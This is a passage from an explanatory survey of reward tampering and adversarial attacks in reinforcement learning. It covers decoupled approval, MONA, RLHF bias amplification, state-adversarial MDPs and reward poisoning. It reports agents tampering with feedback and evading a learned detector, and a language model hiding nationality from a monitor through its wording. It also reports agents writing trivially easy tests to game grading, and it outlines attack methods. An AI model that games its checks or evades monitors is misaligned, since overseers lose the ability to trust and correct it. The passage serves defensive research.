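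A TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so the better choice depends on whether the designer worries more about accidents or unwelcome resistance. Designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick an algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore the inconsistency, while some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm that evaluates the actions the agent will actually take, may naturally consider it.

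Both versions need the reward settings to be private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's own actions. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the current settings. The TI-considering version needs a third assumption, that the settings reveal nothing about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter them to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

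### Learning that the agent cannot influence

An agent that accepts corrections but never plans for them may do things today that its next reward function will penalise. *Uninfluenceable learning* lets it plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent learns its reward function from the user, but its actions don't affect the expected result of that learning.

One way to achieve this is direct learning, in which the agent maximises the reward that the user actually intends. It never observes the intended settings, θᴿ∗, and treats everything the user tells it as evidence about them. Falsifying that evidence would not change θᴿ∗. It would only mislead the agent's own later choices, so every path from the user's data to the reward runs through those choices:

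data → later action → later reward

The agent therefore gains from influencing the data only by making them more informative. On the grid, it goes straight to the user if it knows the user is trustworthy, and it ignores a source it knows to be unreliable.

The agent can cause harm by seeking information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. To judge well, it needs a model of how people's words and actions reflect what they want. It can't learn this model from experience because it never observes θᴿ∗, so designers have to write the model themselves. They often assume that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but this assumption poorly describes data that the agent has tampered with.

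The other approach avoids writing such a model. The agent works out which reward function the user *would* have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and waiting. It then maximises that function in the real world. Nothing it does to the real user changes that function, provided it can learn how users respond and they would respond the same way in the hypothetical situation as in the real one.

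This agent may ignore corrections that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. Suppose the harmless policy is to stand still, but a robot breaks a vase and its owner tells it to keep away from vases. The owner might never have said this if the robot had stood still, so the robot could ignore the instruction.

Both approaches can require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with the TI-ignoring design, this time applied to the learning process. The agent would plan for likely corrections but would have no reason to stop the user from replacing a learning process that had gone wrong.

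### Rewards based on beliefs

These designs protect the reward function but not its inputs. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds can still increase its reward by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

A reward function that took the full history of actions and observations as input could detect that the agent had visited the fake-diamond tile. On that grid, it could reward the agent only for moving up, moving right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable history-based reward function exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task. But a designer who can list the right actions has little need to train an agent. A history-based reward function also can't prevent reward function tampering in general, because it no longer determines the agent's reward once another function has replaced it.

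Bill Hibbard's more practical remedy, proposed in 2012, computes the reward from what the agent believes. An agent that plans ahead keeps a summary of its past, called a belief state, from which it predicts what it will observe next. In the original design, the tampering path ran *a*₁ → θᴼ₂ → *o*₂ → *r*₂. Under Hibbard's proposal, the reward depends on the beliefs, and the observation *o*₂ only helps keep them accurate. An agent that has just taped four diamonds to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty, and then it earns nothing.

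The agent's predictive model may then become a target for tampering. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent's model switches from the first form to the second but the reward function stays the same, the agent's incentives reverse even though the world has not changed. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its predictive model. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence future models, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

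The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by adopting beliefs that it misinterprets. The beliefs must also track what the task is about. On the grid they can, because the camera starts out clear and the agent can clear it again by trying to add a fifth fake. Tracking the real diamonds' positions therefore helps a model trained to predict future images. If no future image could reveal those positions, tracking them would not improve the model's predictions.

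Combining belief-based rewards with a TI-ignoring agent removes both tampering incentives under these assumptions. It does nothing about a badly written objective.

### Acting on one choice and asking about another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, took a different route and changed which action the agent gets feedback on. They worked with the *corrupt feedback MDP*, a model introduced with REALab. It extends the CRMDP to any kind of feedback and lets the agent ask questions. It consists of an ordinary MDP, a set of possible queries, a set of possible feedback and a corruption function *c*. At each step:

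1. In state *s*, the agent takes an action *a* and sends a query *k* to the user.
2. The user gives the true feedback, *d* = δ(*s*, *k*).
3. The world moves to a new state *s*′, and the agent receives *c*(*s*′, *k*, *d*), which may differ from *d*.

The MDP's own reward defines the real task, and researchers use it to evaluate the agent. The agent's designer chooses the feedback rule δ.

In Uesato and colleagues' method, the user answers a query about an action with an *approval* score, which rates the action by all its long-term consequences. Because the score already accounts for later consequences, the agent picks the action with the highest score at each step and ignores later scores. This *myopic optimisation* removes any benefit from preparing to tamper later. The agent can still gain from an action that inflates its own score by tampering immediately.

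A supervisor could prevent that by scoring every action before the agent took it, but the agent would have to wait for a person at each step. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to score the other.

Suppose an assistant can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. If the assistant always asks for a score on the action it has just taken, working scores 1 and pressing scores 10, so it learns to press. Now suppose it asks for a score on a separately chosen action and presses the button half the time. Working then scores 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and pressing scores 0 + 5 = 5. Working leads by 1, as it would without tampering.

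The same cancellation holds in general if the corruption adds an amount *c* that does not depend on the query. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy π in proportion to the observed score multiplied by *g*(*k*), the gradient of log π(*k* | *s*), which is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The average adjustment is

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) *g*(*k*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) *g*(*k*)] + E[*c*] E[*g*(*k*)].

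The last term splits into a product because *c* depends on the action taken, which is independent of *k*. Its second factor is zero:

E[*g*(*k*)] = Σ π(*k* | *s*) × ∇π(*k* | *s*)/π(*k* | *s*) = ∇Σ π(*k* | *s*) = ∇1 = 0.

The corruption adds noise to individual adjustments but leaves their average unchanged. But if an agent asks about its own action, *c* and *g*(*k*) vary together, so the term does not factor and the corruption remains in the average.

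Q-learning needs a further correction even when the draws are independent. When the policy favours the button, the agent both presses it and asks about it more often. Over training as a whole, questions about the button therefore coincide with inflated scores, even though asking causes no inflation. Uesato and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to updates whose queries were less likely. They ran each algorithm 100 times on an example with the same numbers as the assistant's. With the correction, 98 runs favoured the right action more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 15 without it and none when the agent asked about its own actions.

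Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the user is asked about those same actions. For example, an assistant that gets its user hooked on games may raise the user's approval of suggesting more games, but not of anything else. They suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it. The method also needs accurate approval, which decoupling makes harder to give because the user has to judge actions whose results nobody sees.

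### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab in 2020, in a task where the agent collected apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The feedback was the distance between two blocks in the same room. Moving one block corrupted the next reading, and moving the other corrupted every later reading.

A neural network trained beforehand on secure rewards supplied the approval scores in place of the user. It did not penalize disturbing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value written to the blocks and the value the agent read ever differed by more than 10. They averaged the results over 5,000 episodes and two random seeds.

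| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate presumably reflects accidental bumps. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. Its return was 0.3 higher than without decoupling, which is within the variation between seeds.

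Approval feedback and short-sightedness produced most of the improvement over standard RL, before decoupling was added. The agents without decoupling mostly gathered apples and tampered only when their route took them next to a block, which they might then pick up and carry. They also had a large advantage over the standard agent because their feedback came from a network that already knew how to do the task. Each agent trained for roughly 100 million steps, and real users would give fewer and less reliable answers than the network did.

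In a second task, the network that supplied approval had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents then tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling helped most clearly in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned at least 80 per cent of the approver's return in all of them, while the agent without decoupling did so in 35 per cent of the problems.

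The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It reduced the agent's reward according to the estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability rose above one half. When tested on a standard agent it had not been trained on, it caught every episode that contained tampering. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it, and tampered without being cut off in 46 per cent of episodes. This agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, instead of carrying one away.

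The same detector reduced tampering from 6 to 2 per cent when the agent trained on secure rewards, which gave it no reason to tamper, but failed when the agent did have a reason. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detectors with methods that remove the incentive, so that the agent gains nothing from tampering that the detector misses.

### MONA

Agents built on language models can take many steps to complete a task, which gives them more chances to set up a trick in one step and profit from it later. *MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind, calls this multi-step reward hacking if at least two of the steps are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. The method in the title, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the approval and short-sightedness of the REALab agents but does not require decoupling. At each step the agent maximises

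*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Rewards from later steps do not count towards the choice. In the causal diagram, no path leads from an action through later states to anything the agent maximises, so it has no incentive to control those states. An ordinary agent has a possible incentive to control all of them.

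The overseer can prevent a trick without recognising it. The first half of a trick brings no reward by itself, so the agent has no reason to learn it unless the overseer thinks it is useful. By contrast, the detector in REALab had to detect every form of tampering.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivially easy tests, then wrote code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less observed reward, but its code did better on the good tests.

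In the second setting, the same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, but rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's situation favourably and an English applicant's with more doubt. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The MONA model's score stayed the same, at about the best level possible without using nationality.

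The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in the wording. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention it before training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents that planned over many steps blocked the camera, while agents that planned one step at a time with good approval behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

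These settings involve different failures. The programming agent shapes the tests that will later score it, the loan model evades a monitor, and the grid agent falsifies an input. MONA can help with all three because it gives an earlier step no credit for the reward that later steps earn, regardless of how the trick affects the reward process.

More detailed feedback does not have the same effect. In the programming and loan experiments, both methods used the same scores at each step, but only ordinary training passed the final reward back to the first step. Çağatan and Zhao also found that finer credit assignment did not close the gap between observed and hidden reward in their text gridworlds. Prompts to explore and bonuses for varied behaviour did not close it either, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

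### What short-sightedness costs and leaves open

If the approval came from someone who knew the best possible way to do the task, MONA would find it too. If an expert based approval on how well they estimated the task would go if they took over, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. But the agent has no incentive to learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise. MONA would probably not have learned the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

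MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the agent can still write code that checks for each expected test case and returns the stored answer. It can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, an incentive that decoupled approval was designed to remove. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Even then, an agent may complete the first half of a trick for some other reason and find that the second half brings immediate reward.

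The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. One variation on the loan experiment based the approval on the decision a frozen model made from the rewritten application. The agent began to encode nationality again, and the frozen model detected it.

Designers can therefore choose how the overseer decides which actions to approve. In the safest version, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only actions that would help them do so, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Approving actions that the overseer predicts will be useful to the agent is less restrictive, and the main experiments used this method. Traders in a prediction market might foresee more, but those who noticed the hidden nationality could predict a high score. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the final result and scores each action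 by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the original data and tried a less ideal overseer. In the released results for neural-network agents, those given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. Those trained with MONA and perfect approval blocked it in 0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Checking these results confirms what the original runs recorded but does not replicate them.

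Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples of intended and unintended behaviour. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most results come from a single seed. An agent that has learned very little can't do much tampering, so the absence of camera-blocking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the camera-blocking.

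### When the model supplies the answers people rate

RLHF already relies on a form of approval, but the chatbot being trained writes the responses that the raters compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that a model can use this to strengthen a bias that no rater favours.

Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give either good answers that mentioned AI or poor answers that did not whenever a prompt contained the words "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse was true in about 0.1 per cent. Human raters showed a similar pattern. A reward model trained on these rankings learned to favour the word "AI" itself, and further training raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19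 to 100 per cent. Picking the best of 16 answers, without further training, raised it to 60 per cent. The same selection also amplified sexism, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation.

Decoupling would probably not help here, because the raters' judgements were accurate and nothing altered them on the way to the reward model. The bias came with the good answers, so it would remain whichever answers the designers asked about. Even reward models that were not trained on the biased rankings amplified the bias, because they also scored the better answers higher. Existing methods for making preference training more robust did not fully solve the problem without lowering answer quality.

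Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into their model, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop such a link on their own. When they made the biased and unbiased answers similar in quality, the amplification disappeared.

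## What changes when an outsider corrupts the agent's observations?

Decoupled approval, MONA and the designs by Everitt and colleagues all reduce what an agent gains by tampering. They would not stop someone from forging satellite signals to send a self-driving car to the wrong address, because the car gains nothing from the forgery. The forger has a separate goal, such as stealing the cargo, and will pursue it whatever the car's reward is.

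A self-driving car has a reason not to falsify the camera image it steers by, but an outsider who wants it to crash does not. An outsider can also study a defence and look for an attack that gets past it, whereas a worn-out sensor fails in the same way whatever the defence.

### True rewards, false states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, modelled such attacks with the *state-adversarial MDP* (SA-MDP). It adds an adversary, ν, to an ordinary MDP. It also gives each state *s* a set B(*s*) of states that the adversary may show the agent in its place. At each step:

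1. The world is in state *s*, and the adversary shows the agent a state ν(*s*) from B(*s*).
2. The agent chooses an action *a* as if it were in the state it sees, with probability π(*a* | ν(*s*)).
3. The world moves on from the true state *s*, and the agent receives the reward that *a* earns in *s*.

B(*s*) usually contains states close to *s*, such as every position within ten metres of the car's true position. To keep the theory manageable, Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary always shows the same false state for a given true state.

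In an SA-MDP, the agent receives the true reward but may observe a false state, unlike in the CRMDP, where only the reward it sees may be false.

A partially observable MDP also gives the agent imperfect observations, but it fixes the probability of each observation in each state. The adversary in an SA-MDP instead picks the observation that most harms the agent's particular policy, so the observations change if the designers change the policy.

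### A policy that earns nothing under attack

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states, in each of which the agent can stay or move on.

| True state | Reward for staying | Reward for moving on | Next state after moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 1 | S2 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 | S3 |
| S3 | 1 | 0 | S1 |

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Without an adversary, the best policy is to move from S1 to S2, and to stay put in S2 or S3. This earns 100 from any starting state.

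Now suppose the adversary can show any state in place of any other. When the agent is in S1, the adversary shows it S2, so it stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the adversary shows it S1, so it moves on and again earns nothing. The policy that was best without an adversary now earns 0 from every starting state.

An adversary can't change an agent's behavior by corrupting observations the agent ignores. The table shows what several policies earn under the worst attack. The figures for the policy that stays nine times in ten follow from the same rewards and discount.

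| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay nine times in ten, at random | 61 | 66 | 63 |

There are eight deterministic policies, and six of them stay in some states and move on in others. The adversary can defeat all six by showing the agent whichever state triggers the wrong action. The other two are "always stay" and "always move on", and neither does at least as well as the coin from every starting state. In an ordinary MDP, for any random policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well. Zhang and colleagues' example proves that this isn't always true in an SA-MDP. Always staying still earns twice as much as the coin from S2 or S3, so the coin isn't better from every starting state.

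The same example shows that an optimal policy may not exist, if "optimal" means at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Always staying earns 100 from S2 and S3, so an optimal policy would have to earn 100 from them too. To do that, it would have to stay whichever state it saw, including S1, because otherwise the adversary could show it S1 while it was in S2 and make it leave. But always staying earns nothing from S1, where tossing a coin earns 50, so the designer has to decide which starting states matter more. The proof covers policies that use only the current observation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies with memory might do better.

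### Penalising abrupt changes in behaviour

The coin loses nothing under attack because it behaves the same way whatever it sees. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general bound. For any policy, the most that the worst adversary can take away from any starting state is at most

α × *D*, where α = 2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × *R*max.

Here γ is the discount factor (0.99 in the example) and *R*max is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. *D* measures how much the policy's action probabilities can change when the adversary replaces a state with a false one it may show. It is the largest total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. This distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

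The bound is very loose. In the three-state example, α is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound therefore rules out a total loss only if *D* is below about 0.005. It is more useful as a guide to training, because it implies that designers can limit the damage by keeping *D* small.

For a robot, the policy typically outputs an average action μ(*s*) and adds random noise with a fixed spread σ. *D* is hard to compute directly, but a standard inequality bounds it by the KL divergence, which in this case is proportional to the squared change in the average action. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training objective, which in slightly simplified form is

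½ × Σₛ max ‖μ(*ŝ*) − μ(*s*)‖²/σ².

For each state *s* that the agent visits, training searches B(*s*) for the false state *ŝ* that would change the action most, and penalises that change. An ordinary gradient search starting at *ŝ* = *s* would get stuck because the gradient there is zero, so the researchers either added noise to the search or calculated an upper limit on how much the network's output could change. For agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value, they used a different penalty, which applies when a false state could make another action's estimated value exceed that of the preferred action.

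The experiments compared agents with and without the penalty on simulated robots and Atari games. For the robots, an attack strength of 0.075 means that each number in the normalised description of the state can shift by up to 0.075. For the games, 1/255 means that each pixel's brightness can shift by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives average scores, using the version of the penalty that held up best under attack in each task.

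| Task | Attack strength | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, strongest attack | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid (robot) | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Pong | 1/255 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1/255 | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
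| BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

In Pong, the ordinary agent went from winning every point to losing every point because of changes to its observations that a person would not notice. Attacking agents during training did not fix this alone, and it sometimes made them much worse. A Hopper agent trained with half its steps under attack scored only 174 even when nobody was attacking it.

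For Pong, the researchers also proved that no attack of this strength would change any of the agent's actions, so its score was guaranteed. They thought such guarantees on total reward were impossible for most tasks. Researchers have since developed methods that guarantee some level of performance under perturbed observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews these methods.

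The penalty can also suppress changes in behaviour that the agent needs. In the three-state example, an agent that always stays incurs no penalty but earns nothing from S1.

### Attackers that learn

The scores under attack depend on which attacks the researchers thought to try. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for the worst attack more systematically. Once an agent's policy is fixed, its attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the false states it can show the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The attacker can therefore learn by standard reinforcement learning, without access to the agent's internals.

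On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an ordinary PPO agent scored 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest of the older attacks. Under the learned attack it scored −872, because it ran in the wrong direction. An agent trained with the smoothness penalty scored 3,412 under that older attack and 2,511 under the learned one.

These failures can occur even without a neural network that misreads its inputs. In a small gridworld, the researchers computed the best policy exactly, yet an adversary that shifted the agent's apparent position by one cell could still make it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy with a simple memory of only eight internal states almost eliminated the effect of the attack. Memory helps because an agent facing a fixed adversary is in a partially observable MDP, where past observations and actions carry information about the true state.

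The researchers then trained agents and attackers in turn, so that each learned to beat the latest version of the other. The table shows the results with and without memory and the smoothness penalty, at an attack strength of 0.15. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot.

| Training | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
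| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Alternating training | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Alternating training with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Alternating training with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did little, presumably because an agent trained without an attacker has no reason to learn to use its memory against one. The combination did best on both robots. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes, while alternating training can teach the agent a safer plan. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of a traveller who must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog the wide bridge may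 be the better choice, even if the traveller learns to walk more smoothly across the narrow one.

Alternating training takes a lot of experience because the attacker needs as much as the agent. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by calculating the attacker's best move from the agent's estimates of future reward, since the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. On HalfCheetah, their method's worst score across all the attacks they tried was 4,647 after one million training steps. The best PPO agent, which used alternating training, had a worst score of 3,504 after ten million steps.

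No method did best on all four of their robots. The simpler smoothness penalty had the highest worst-case score on Walker2d, and a PPO agent with that penalty had the highest on Ant. Robust agents can also score lower when nobody attacks. On HalfCheetah without an attack, an ordinary agent using SAC, the algorithm underlying theirs, scored 10,985, while the agent that held up best under attack scored 6,027. The ordinary agent's score fell to −51 under attack.

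The strength of the training attacks also matters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very strong attacks can make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing, while weak ones teach it little about resisting attacks. On the Ant task, Nakanishi and colleagues had to mix attacked and clean observations because one version of their method became too pessimistic when trained only on attacked ones.

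### Attacks that change the scene

All of these defences are designed for false observations that are numerically close to the true ones. Small changes to the pixels of a street scene leave the pedestrians where they are. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator to produce a realistic picture of a different situation. One version removes the pedestrians from the image of a crossing. Another shows the car a continuous, imaginary journey in which it has already passed the crossing, when it is really still approaching.

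In Pong, agents with the smoothness penalty lost nearly every point under both versions. In a driving simulator, an ordinary agent scored 40.3 without an attack and 6.2 under the imaginary journey, while an agent with the penalty scored 3.7 under the same attack. More recent defences use the agent's history to reconstruct the true image. In the game Freeway, an agent with one of these defences scored at least 28.5 when the attacker changed pixels by up to 15 brightness levels, but only 10.6 under the imaginary journey.

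The guarantee for Pong covers only changes of one brightness level, so these results do not contradict it. They show that a guarantee gives little protection against an attacker who isn't restricted to the changes it covers.

Sun and colleagues assume a powerful attacker that sees the true state in real time, knows the agent's policy and defences, and can replace the whole image. A thief with a GPS transmitter would know much less. The attack also has weaknesses. If pedestrians suddenly vanish, the image no longer fits what the agent saw a moment earlier. The imaginary journey avoids such jumps, but it drifts so far from reality that a single true observation could expose it. A second sensor that the attacker cannot reach would therefore be valuable, as in the cross-checking theorem for corrupt rewards.

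### Choosing for the worst case

Instead of making the policy less sensitive, an agent can keep track of the states it might really be in. It starts with every possible state. After each observation, it discards those that the attacker could not have disguised as what it sees. After each action, it works out where the remaining states could have led. If *M* is the set that remains and *Q*(*m*, *a*) is the estimated long-run value of action *a* in state *m*, the agent chooses

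the action *a* with the largest value of min *Q*(*m*, *a*) over all *m* in *M*.

Suppose a car's GPS reading is consistent with ten positions. Turning left is worth 20 in nine of them and −100 in the tenth, where there is a canal. Going straight is worth 5 in all ten. Turning left is worth 8 on average, so an agent that treated the error as random would turn left. But an attacker can send this reading only when the car is beside the canal, so an agent that guards against the worst case would go straight.

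In earlier work, agents used this worst-case reasoning both when learning values and when acting. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two uses in a gridworld, a continuous version of it and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Most of the protection came from using worst-case reasoning to choose actions. Agents that trained under attack but learned and acted normally did about as well as standard Q-learning, so designers cannot save computing time by being cautious only during training.

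The rule has other drawbacks. In the gridworld, the set of possible states rarely shrank to one, so the agent was too cautious when nobody was attacking it. The agent also needs to know how far the attacker can shift an observation. The rule would not help against an attacker who exceeds the assumed limit, because the agent might then discard the true state. In the two continuous tasks, the agent also used an exact model of how the environment changes.

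### Poisoning the reward during training

An outsider can also corrupt the feedback an agent learns from, which is called *reward poisoning*. False rewards during training can teach the agent a bad policy that it keeps after the attacker has gone. They have no effect once training has ended and the policy is fixed.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants the agent to learn a particular target policy. The attacker sees each action and its true reward, then decides what reward to report. The paper calls a task *attackable* if the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in nearly every episode while the sum of all the changes to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

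For example, suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 trips by route A, which has a reward of 0.8, or route B, which has a reward of 0.5. The attacker wants the robot to use B, so he reports B's reward truthfully but reports 0.3 whenever the robot takes A. A good learner soon stops taking A. If it tries A 100 times in all, the attacker lowers the reported rewards by a total of 100 × 0.5 = 50. The robot loses 0.3 on each of the other 9,900 trips, or 2,970 in total. The attacker's changes are small in total because he alters a report only when the robot takes A, and the better the robot learns, the less often it does so.

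Some tasks resist this attack even if the learner has no special defence. Suppose B is worth 0.4, and the robot knows that B always pays exactly half as much as A. The robot can then infer from thousands of truthful rewards for B that A is worth 0.8. To hide this, the attacker would also have to falsify the reward for B on nearly every trip, so the number of falsified rewards would grow in proportion to the length of training.

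Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for whether a task is attackable in *linear MDPs*, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The task is attackable if and only if some set of false rewards makes the target action strictly better than every alternative, in every state the target policy visits, without changing the rewards the target policy earns. A computer can check this efficiently. The researchers also approximated several more complex environments as linear MDPs, and the test predicted which of them would be easy to poison, but it gives no guarantee for the original environments.

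### Learning under a corruption budget

Other researchers design learning algorithms whose losses grow only gradually with the amount of corruption. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for finite MDPs whose regret is at most on the order of

min{1/Δ, √*T*} + *C*.

This leaves out logarithmic factors and the size of the MDP. The terms are:

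- Regret, as in the CRMDP, is the true reward lost compared with the best policy.
- *T* is the number of episodes.
- Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the second best. When it is large, the agent can find the best policy quickly.
- *C* is the total amount of corruption, which may affect rewards, transitions or both.

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, and *C* is the extra loss from the attack. No algorithm can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to *C* in the worst case. Some earlier bounds grew with *C*², which for *C* = 50 is 2,500 instead of 50. The algorithm doesn't need the value of *C* in advance, because it runs several learners side by side, each designed for a different value. Learners designed for high values are safe but slower than those designed for low values, which may fail.

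The delivery robot lost 2,970 to an attack that falsified its rewards by a total of 50, but this doesn't violate the bound, because the two papers count corruption differently. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker fixes the false rewards before the agent acts, and they count the largest falsification in every episode, even if the agent never sees it. The false reward for route A was in place on all 10,000 trips, so by their count *C* is 5,000. An attacker who can react to each action gets the same effect with far less corruption.

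*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies this stronger attacker in a simpler problem, where each episode is a single choice among *K* actions, each described by *d* numbers. Learners in such problems often give extra weight to rewards from actions they seldom try. If a learner tries an action 1 per cent of the time, it multiplies the reward by 100, which also multiplies the effect of any falsification by an attacker who waits for that action. Di and Gu's algorithm limits regret to the order of √(*dT* log *K*) + *dC*, where *C* now counts only changes to rewards that the learner sees. No algorithm can improve on the second term by more than logarithmic factors. But the learner has to know the attacker's budget in advance, and in practice it probably won't.

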